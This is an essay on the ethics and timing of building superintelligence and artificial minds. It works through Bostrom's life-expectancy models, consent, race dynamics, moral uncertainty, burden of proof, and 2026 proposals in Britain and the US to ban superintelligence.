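Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average. If we build superintelligence and it goes well, the average rises to *N* years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a risk *p* of failure, the average number of years people can expect is (1 − *p*) × *N*. The gamble therefore raises people's expected years only if:

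*p* < 1 − 40/*N*

| Average years left if AI succeeds | The gamble adds expected years if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 1,400 | 97% |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the same calculation with the figures in the second and fourth rows. People would live for about 1,400 years on average if their yearly risk of dying stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient who would otherwise soon die of heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. He considers only the interests of existing people and sets aside any digital minds that might matter morally.

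The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live if superintelligence went well. With a 10% risk of death, they can expect an average of 45 more years if success would give them 50, but 900 if it would give them 1,000. So the argument for taking a very large risk assumes that superintelligence would more or less abolish ageing, which is a much bolder claim than that it would cure many diseases.

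### When to build

In his next model, Bostrom considers how long humanity should wait while researchers make superintelligence safer, much as a patient might postpone an operation until surgeons have found a safer technique. He assumes that each person's yearly chance of dying is 2.5% before superintelligence arrives, which gives an average remaining life of 40 years, and about 0.07% afterwards. He also assumes that safety work during the wait cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year.

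If people wait too long, more of them die before the launch than the extra safety is worth. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of dying before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the yearly risk afterwards, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. If safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105, and the formula gives about 19%. In other words, we should launch when there is still nearly a one-in-five chance that everyone will die. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times for various cases, including these:

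| Risk if we launch today | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 6.8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Very slow safety work can favour an early launch, because waiting achieves so little.

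Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. People should usually wait longer if they care less about the distant future or are reluctant to gamble with the years they already have, and wait less if life would be much better after superintelligence. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until we can build superintelligence, then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

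The assumption that 2.5% of people die each year overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of 8 billion. The model has three times as many people dying in the first year because it spreads the risk of death evenly over a lifetime, when most of that risk comes in old age. At 0.8%, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk from launching has fallen to about 6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to about eleven years. This overcorrects, since people's risk of dying rises as they get older, but spreading the risk evenly accounts for much of the model's urgency.

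Better medicine would also make superintelligence less urgent. Bostrom says that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of us would still be alive. So the medical successes that Andreessen hopes AI will bring could be a reason to develop its most dangerous forms more slowly. Bostrom doubts that less advanced AI will reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials, but a superintelligence's cures might need trials too.

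In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does argue for speed, but he limits the argument's scope. In an online discussion of the paper, he says he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as correct all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible view.

Even if we have a duty to build superintelligence eventually, we may not have a duty to build it now. Someone who promises to repay a loan within ten years doesn't break the promise by waiting until next year. In a September 2026 essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,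 agreed that developers need to pace the frontier. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported.

Andreessen is right that such a slowdown could lead to deaths, but it could also prevent them. If superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived, about 62 million people would die because of a year's delay. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the risk of superintelligence killing all 8 billion of us by more than 0.8 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only one death in ten, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough.

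A badly designed pause could still do more harm than good. Bostrom warns that work might move to less scrupulous developers or to the military, that a pause too early could make people less willing to pause later, and that a brief moratorium could become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. These dangers are good reasons to be careful about how we slow down, but they do not create a duty to build AI quickly.

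### Why a good bet is not a duty

A gamble on superintelligence can raise average life expectancy without being good for everyone. Suppose success would add ten years to each person's life, but there is a 15% chance that everyone will die instead. If people have 40 years left on average, the gamble raises that to an expected 42.5. Someone with 5 years left gains, because they can now expect 12.75, but a child with 70 years left loses, because they can expect only 68. Bostrom recognises this conflict and says that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want superintelligence soon. He adds that if we give priority to people who are worse off, we should probably launch it earlier.

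Bostrom notes that the risk in his calculation could also stand for the proportion of people we expect to die. A launch that was certain to kill 95 people in every 100 and gave each survivor 1,000 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 50. Hardly anyone would think this launch permissible, and Bostrom doesn't say that it is. So raising life expectancy can't be enough to make a launch permissible, let alone a duty.

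Even if the gamble would increase each person's expected years of life, people might still reasonably refuse it. Bostrom observes that few of us would toss a coin to either double our remaining years or die immediately, even if winning added an extra year. We have no duty to live as long as we can, since such a duty would make mountaineering wrong. And if people may refuse to gamble with their own lives, a duty to help them can hardly require others to take the gamble on their behalf.

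A patient with heart disease can decide to have a dangerous operation, but a surgeon who operated without asking would wrong the patient, even if surgery was the best option and it succeeded. A company that launched a dangerous superintelligence would be like a surgeon who operated on everyone in the world without asking.

Medical researchers already have rules for exposing people to risk. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make germs more dangerous, describes three principles for research on human subjects. Researchers must give people a choice about what happens to them, make sure that the benefits outweigh the risks, and share the benefits and burdens fairly. A calculation that AI would raise life expectancy addresses only the second principle. Even consent may not be enough, because *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical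 research* suggests that some offers, such as those that ask for heroic self-sacrifice or exploit people who have no other hope, should not be made even to willing and competent adults.

One objection is that we impose risks on each other all the time. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and if every risk needed everyone's consent, nobody could build a hospital. But a careful driver creates only a tiny risk, pedestrians use the same roads, and the public has some say in the rules. A public decision might similarly permit a small risk from AI. A company that decided on its own to take a 10% chance of killing everyone could not defend its decision this way.

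Chan and Harris would raise a deeper objection, because they think failing to prevent harm is as bad as causing it. If they are right, we can't defend a decision not to build AI by saying it only lets people die. But a doctor who respects a patient's refusal of life-saving surgery also fails to prevent a death, and she does nothing wrong. Consent therefore matters even if there is no moral difference between killing and letting die.

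None of this counts against building a safe diagnostic tool, which puts nobody's life at risk without their agreement. The argument from rescue is strongest for AI of that kind and weakens as the AI becomes more dangerous.

### Who would have the duty

Harris thinks individuals, companies and societies all ought to support medical research. He compares taking part in it to jury service in Britain, where most adults are liable to serve but the courts call only some. If we have a collective duty to develop medical AI, most people might similarly do their share by paying taxes and occasionally letting researchers use their medical records, and nobody would have to become a programmer.

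Companies have more money and expertise than individuals, so people can reasonably expect more of them. But a company can usually help people in many ways, and unless its position is like that of the firm with the shelved cancer program, it is hard to see why it must choose AI. Companies also hope to profit from AI, which gives them a motive to present building it as a duty.

A state is a more plausible candidate for this duty. It already has some responsibility for its citizens' health, it can fund research that no company would find profitable, and it can make decisions about risk on the public's behalf. But its duty is to protect people's health, and clean air or vaccines may do this better than AI. It also can't consent to the risk on behalf of people in other countries, whom a dangerous superintelligence would threaten just as much.

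Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. That is a good reason not to let the people who expect to gain the most decide how much risk to take.

### "Others will build it anyway"

Developers sometimes say that if they don't build advanced AI, someone else will. This claim weakens the argument from rescue, because if another swimmer is about to reach the drowning child, you no longer have to jump in. If AI will cure cancer whether or not a particular company builds it, the company can claim credit only for making the cure arrive sooner or more safely.

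Chan and Harris answer part of this using Brassington's example of two housemates, Jack and Meg. Jack never cleans the kitchen, because Meg will always do it. They argue that Jack wrongs Meg by leaving her all the work, even though the kitchen gets clean. But this is a point about sharing a burden fairly, and AI companies are competing to do the work, not complaining that their rivals have left it all to them.

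A better version of the argument is that a careful company should build AI so that a careless one doesn't build it first. This could be right, depending on how rivals respond. Suppose a careless company would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careful one would run a 6% risk. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 8%. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry and adds 3 percentage points to each one's risk, the risks become 9% and 13%, and the overall risk is 11%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

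Each company may also believe that it is the safest. If five companies join the race because each distrusts the other four, most of them must be wrong about being the safest, and together they may have created the race they cite as their reason for joining.

The claim that others will build AI anyway can also be self-fulfilling. One company acting alone may be unable to stop superintelligence, but several companies or governments acting together might be able to slow it down. The claim is then an argument for an agreement, such as the coordination Amodei proposes.

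If no agreement is possible and a careful company would make the world safer by joining the race, it may have a reason to join, and perhaps even a duty. But this would be a duty to reduce the danger, and the company might do that just as well by studying how to make other people's systems safe. If it joins and takes the lead, it can pause to test its system before a rival catches up. Bostrom thinks this is one of the more attractive kinds of pause, although he says any lead is currently only a few months. A company that joined because it would be more careful than its rivals has an especially strong reason to pause, because if it isn't more careful, it has lost its justification for joining.

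## How to decide when the theories disagree, and who must prove their case

On the total view, the laboratory should create the artificial minds. If happiness in new lives has no moral weight, the laboratory should build the tool instead. The director may find good arguments on both sides and still have to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice.

Philosophers call her position moral uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about the facts, such as the 5% risk that the minds will be miserable. She could know exactly how their lives would go and still be unsure whether their happiness is a reason to create them.

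### Three ways to choose

Suppose the director thinks there is a 55% chance that the total view is right. She gives the other 45% to what we'll call the strict asymmetry, the view that misery in new lives counts in full but happiness doesn't count. Philosophers call these levels of confidence credences.

She could follow the theory she thinks is most likely, a method Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended. She would then create the minds. This method is easy to use, but it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose a diner thinks that eating meat is probably fine, but that there is a 45% chance it is almost as bad as murder. If he would enjoy lentils nearly as much as steak, ordering the steak seems reckless.

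The result can also depend on how the director counts theories. She might split the total view into one version on which welfare is pleasure and another on which it is getting what one wants. If she finds them equally likely, she gives each 27.5%, and the strict asymmetry becomes her most likely theory even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything. She could split the strict asymmetry too, but it isn't obvious when she should stop splitting theories.

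Another method is to maximise expected value across theories. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for cases where we can compare how much is at stake on different theories. For each option, the director multiplies its value on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. She then chooses the option with the highest total. People already treat ordinary risks like this. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing closes it, although it will probably stand.

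Bostrom and Ord suggested imagining a parliament instead. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so the total view has 55 seats out of 100 and the strict asymmetry has 45. The delegates bargain and then vote. If the 55 could always outvote the 45, this would be no better than following the most likely theory. Bostrom therefore proposes that the delegates bargain as if each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which gives the larger group a reason to offer the smaller one something.

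### How confident the director would have to be

Let *c* be the director's credence in the total view, so that 1 − *c* is her credence in the strict asymmetry. Creating the minds is worth +6 million units on the total view and −3.5 million on the strict asymmetry, as we calculated earlier. Its expected value, in millions of units, is therefore:

6*c* − 3.5(1 − *c*) = 9.5*c* − 3.5

Doing nothing is worth 0, so creating the minds is better than doing nothing if *c* is more than about 37%. The tool is worth 2 million on both views, so creating the minds is better than building the tool if *c* is more than about 58%. A director whose credence in the total view is 55% should build the tool, even though she thinks that view is probably right.

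The same 58% appeared earlier as the weight that happiness in new lives would need for the minds to be the better choice. It is the same here because a 58% chance that happiness counts in full has the same expected value as certainty that it counts at 58% of its full weight.

Now suppose the laboratory could wait for further research, which would cut the chance of bad lives from 5% to 1% but raise the loss to existing people from 1 million units to 1.5 million. Each mind's expected happiness would be 9.9 units and its expected misery 0.5. Creating a million minds later would then be worth 9.9 − 0.5 − 1.5 = +7.9 million on the total view, and −0.5 − 1.5 = −2 million on the strict asymmetry.

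| Option | Total view | Strict asymmetry | Better than doing nothing if *c* is above | Better than the tool if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create the minds now | +6 million | −3.5 million | 37% | 58% |
| Create the minds later | +7.9 million | −2 million | 20% | 40% |
| Build the tool | +2 million | +2 million | Always better | – |

Creating the minds later is better than creating them now on both views. The director can therefore rule out creating them now without deciding which view is right or how to handle moral uncertainty. Waiting also makes creating the minds easier to justify. With a credence of 55%, if she can wait, she should create them later instead of building the tool.

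However, someone might cancel the project during the wait. On the total view, waiting is better only if the chance of cancellation is below about 24%, because a higher chance would bring the expected 7.9 million below 6 million. On the strict asymmetry, cancellation would be a good outcome. So people who agree to wait may still disagree about how easy it should be to restart the project.

Waiting also gives the imaginary parliament something to bargain over. If the delegates chose between creating the minds later and building the tool by a vote with an uncertain outcome, then by their own standards the total view's delegates could expect about +5.2 million and the strict asymmetry's about −0.2 million. If the laboratory could instead build the tool now and also create the minds later, the result would be worth +9.9 million on the total view and 0 on the strict asymmetry, so both groups would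 do better by agreeing to that. They have much less to trade in the original case, which allows only one option.

### Whether values are comparable

These calculations assume that a unit of value on the total view is worth the same as a unit on the strict asymmetry. This is fairly natural here, because the two views agree about existing people and so give the tool the same score. But someone might believe that each unit matters twice as much if the strict asymmetry is right. Creating the minds now would then beat creating nothing only if our credence in the total view were above 54%, rather than 37%, and would beat creating the tool only if it were above 73%, rather than 58%. It is hard to say what would count as evidence for one exchange rate over another.

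Theories that imply enormous stakes may also dominate the decision. If we replace the strict asymmetry with the view that happiness can offset misery in new lives but otherwise counts for nothing, creating the minds results in a loss of 1 million units, however many there are. With a million minds, the director needs a credence of about 43% in the total view to prefer them to the tool. With a billion minds, if existing people still lose only 1 million units, she needs about 0.04%, so she would have to act on the total view even if she were 99.9% sure that it is false.

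MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that ordinary expected-value reasoning has the same problem, since a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can outweigh anything. They are right, but this may only show that we should be suspicious of expected value in both cases.

One way to prevent domination is to put every theory on the same scale, scoring its best option 1 and its worst 0. The director would then need a credence of about 50% in the total view to create the billion minds. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer a more sophisticated way of rescaling theories whose values we can't compare. But any such method prevents a theory from counting for more when far more really is at stake according to it. Adding a dreadful option that nobody would choose, such as creating the minds in order to torture them, also shrinks the differences between the other options and can change which of them comes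 out best.

Strict prohibitions are harder to weigh. Suppose the director has a credence of 95% in the total view and 5% in the view that it is always wrong to create a being without its consent, whatever good would come of it. On the total view, creating the minds now is 4 million units better than building the tool. The prohibition outweighs this only if breaking it is at least 76 million units worse than building the tool. Someone who believes in the prohibition cannot give such a number, because they think no amount of good can justify an exception.

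If violating a prohibition on creating artificial minds counts as infinitely bad, then even a one-in-a-billion chance that the prohibition is correct would be enough to stop a laboratory from creating them. But there is presumably also a tiny chance that we have a strict duty to create them. If violating that duty also counts as infinitely bad, the calculation gives no answer.

For theories that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest a points system in which an option gets one point from a theory for each option it beats, weighted by credence in that theory. The total view gives 2 points to the minds, 1 to the tool and 0 to doing nothing. If the believer in the prohibition ranks the tool first and the minds last, the minds win when the director's credence in the total view is above two-thirds, so at 95% she would create them.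 The believer will object that other theories have outvoted a duty that was supposed to be absolute. I don't think any method can meet this objection and also stop very unlikely theories from deciding everything. The director may have to set a level of credence above which she treats a prohibition as binding, and admit that the level is somewhat arbitrary.

Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, deny that moral uncertainty affects what we ought to do. A slave owner who sincerely believed that slavery was permissible still did wrong. This is a good reason to distinguish what is right from what is sensible given one's beliefs. A doctor who prescribes the drug that the evidence favours has acted sensibly even if it harms the patient. The director can likewise use the thresholds to work out what it would be sensible to do, but they don't show that she has a duty to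 do it.

To conclude that the laboratory has a duty to create the minds, she would also need to believe that people must bring about the best outcome. Suppose she is 80% confident in the total view and thinks that, if it is right, there is a 50% chance that people must bring about the best outcome. Then, considering only this argument, she should think it 40% likely that the laboratory has this duty.

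### Decisions that nobody can undo

If the director creates the minds and later changes her view, she can't simply undo her decision, because switching them off might be killing them. Butlin and Lappas ask whether it would matter morally to turn a conscious system off temporarily, or to copy it and run several copies from that point. A saved mind that somebody will restart seems more like a patient under anaesthetic than a dead one. But a laboratory that saved its minds and never ran them again would have done something close to killing them. If the minds were miserable, ending their lives might be a mercy, though it could still wrong a mind that wanted to live.

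A decision not to create minds is usually easier to revise than a decision to create them. The laboratory can create some next year, and although a later design may produce different minds, nobody will have lost anything by the change. The main exception is that some people may die in the meantime. Their deaths count against delaying a medical tool that would have saved them, but not against delaying the laboratory's minds, which make existing people worse off. Another exception is that humanity may go extinct, leaving nobody to reconsider the decision.

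Keeping the decision open is worth more if we expect to learn something. Suppose the director is evenly divided between the total view and the strict asymmetry. If she has to commit today, creating the minds later has an expected value of 2.95 million units, compared with 2 million for the tool. But if she will find out during the wait which view is right, and the tool will still be available, she can create the minds if the total view is right and build the tool if it isn't. That plan has an expected value of 4.95 million units.

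Philosophers have argued about the procreation asymmetry since the 1960s, so she probably shouldn't count on an answer. She is more likely to learn whether a particular design can suffer, and the chance of learning that is also a good reason to wait.

The argument from reversibility is that we should accept some loss from waiting when an error would be hard to correct and time would help us avoid it. This doesn't make irreversible decisions wrong in themselves, since having a child and wiping out a disease are irreversible too.

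Releasing an AI tool can also be irreversible. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, from the Society for Computers & Law, describes a November 2026 report by British MPs, who heard that nobody can reliably recall some AI models once people have copied them widely. A model might turn out to be dangerous after it is too late to withdraw it, and this worry doesn't depend on whether the model has interests of its own.

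### Who has to make the case

People who disagree about AI often disagree about who bears the burden of proof. We have seen that describing inaction as "the default" doesn't settle whether it is permissible to not build AI. But somebody has to decide what to do in the meantime, and two well-known principles can guide that decision.

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That version does not specify who has to provide the evidence. A stronger version, which a group of scientists and activists published in 1998 as the Wingspread Statement, puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with a risky activity.

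The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as an alternative. He thinks people should be free to innovate unless those who want to restrict them can show good evidence of harm. He also wants regulators to count the benefits a restriction would prevent, not just the harms.

More is right that inaction can be dangerous. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including the precautions themselves. Building medical AI might cause a disaster, but failing to build it might let patients die, so a rule against taking any serious risk doesn't help us choose.

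The proactionary principle works best when the people who take a risk are the ones who will suffer if it goes wrong, and when they can stop if it does, as with a new kind of bicycle. It suits artificial minds poorly because the company would keep the profits, while the minds would bear the harm and couldn't object beforehand. If restrictions have to wait for evidence of harm, that evidence may come from minds that are already suffering.

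How much proof we should demand also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the laboratory's minds have good lives. On the total view, creating them now is worth, in millions of units:

10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 1 = 60*p* − 51

This is better than doing nothing only if *p* is above 85%, and better than the tool only if *p* is above about 88%. The usual standard in civil court, that a claim is more likely true than not, would be much too low here. The laboratory puts *p* at 95%, which is high enough. Under the strict asymmetry, no evidence about the minds' happiness would be enough.

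It therefore makes sense to put the burden of proof on those who want to create artificial minds or build AI that could endanger everyone. For a safe diagnostic tool, the burden should fall on those who want to stop it. Anyone who claims that other people have a duty to build something must also argue for that claim, and so must anyone who claims that building it is wrong. However, a burden of proof should normally be possible to meet. A rule that nobody may build artificial minds until experts agree about machine consciousness could amount to a permanent ban, and its supporters should defend it as one.

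According to the Society for Computers & Law, AI developers told the MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it. The MPs want a regulator with the power to demand independent checks and to delay or prohibit a model's release, so that developers would have to convince someone else that a model is safe.

### What existing rules presume

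Most legal systems that value individual liberty let people do whatever the law doesn't forbid. In 1979, the English judge Robert Megarry applied this principle when he held that the police had acted lawfully in tapping an antique dealer's telephone, because no law prohibited it. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the tapping had violated the dealer's rights, and Parliament passed a law on phone tapping in 1985. As this case shows, people can usually use a new technology until lawmakers restrict it, and those who want a restriction must argue for it.

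Medicines are one exception, since a company can't sell them until a regulator approves them. The United States has chosen not to treat AI this way. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, although it includes measures against national security risks.

Butlin and Lappas reverse the presumption for conscious AI. Their five principles cover research aims and procedures, the sharing of knowledge, and public statements. Under one of them, organisations should try to develop conscious systems only if this would significantly help people prevent the mistreatment of such systems or understand their benefits and risks. The organisations should also have effective ways to minimise suffering. So it isn't enough for a laboratory to say that the minds it creates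 would probably be happy. The principles are voluntary, though investors and other funders could insist on them. Butlin and Lappas intend them for the period up to the first plausibly conscious systems, and expect to need different ones if people learn to build minds reliably.

Public campaigns have concentrated on danger. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that people could do so safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, as Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The statement has no legal force. It places the burden of proof on those who want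 to build superintelligence, though they could at least in principle meet it.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026, which also has no legal force, makes a similar demand and calls for humans to remain in charge of AI. It also opposes legal personhood for AI and the design of systems that would deserve it. Someone could support this for the sake of humans, who would otherwise have to share their rights, or for the sake of the AI systems, which might suffer.

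The British bill goes further. ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti leads, drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that could cause serious damage to the country's security because it could overcome or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Anyone who intentionally tried to develop one could go to prison for life. Hoping to produce "benefits of any kind" would be no defence, even for a scientist who believed she had a duty to cure cancer with superintelligence.

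The draft also covers recklessness. If a developer's work had materially improved an AI's ability to do certain things, such as hacking or manipulating people, the court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. But the government would also have to justify its demands. Before ministers could require developers to take precautions against such improvements, they would have to explain to Parliament why the precautions were adequate and no more restrictive than necessary.

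Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an ordinary MP rather than the government, and Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that ministers don't think a ban is the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date for the bill's second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's general principles. MPs probably didn't reach it that day, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he will seek an international agreement on AI safety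 while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

Bernie Sanders's US bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying such systems, as Cappelletti (2026) explains in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. According to The Standard, the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computer operations, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

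Sanders introduced the Senate version on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. Both went to committees, and neither has become law. Common Dreams reports that Sanders was still calling for a ban in late November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

| Rule or proposal | Who has to make the case | Main concern | Latest status |
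|---|---|---|---|
| What is not forbidden is allowed | Those who want a restriction | Individual liberty | The usual legal presumption |
| Butlin and Lappas's principles | Those who want to build conscious AI | Moral status | Voluntary |
| October 2025 statement | Those who want to build superintelligence | Danger | No legal force |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Those who want to build superintelligence | Mostly danger, partly moral status | No legal force |
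| British bill | Nobody could justify superintelligence; ministers must justify the precautions they require | Danger | Not law; no government support |
| American bill | Nobody could justify superintelligence; developers must get approval for other advanced AI | Danger | Not law; referred to committees |

None of these imposes a duty to build AI. The nearest thing is a policy aim described in *Artificial intelligence update*, where Narayan (2026), the British minister for AI, writes that the government is determined that Britain should develop and benefit from the most advanced systems. But a laboratory could close, and even the government could change its aim, without breaking any rule.

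The bills also do little to settle whether anyone may create artificial minds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an artificial person wouldn't have to be superintelligent, since ordinary humans aren't. The American bill might still cover one, because Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A simulated human brain like Emma could therefore count as a superintelligence. Under the British definition, she would count only if she could threaten the country's security. A company could obey the British ban and still create a million minds like hers, happy or miserable, as long as they posed no such threat.
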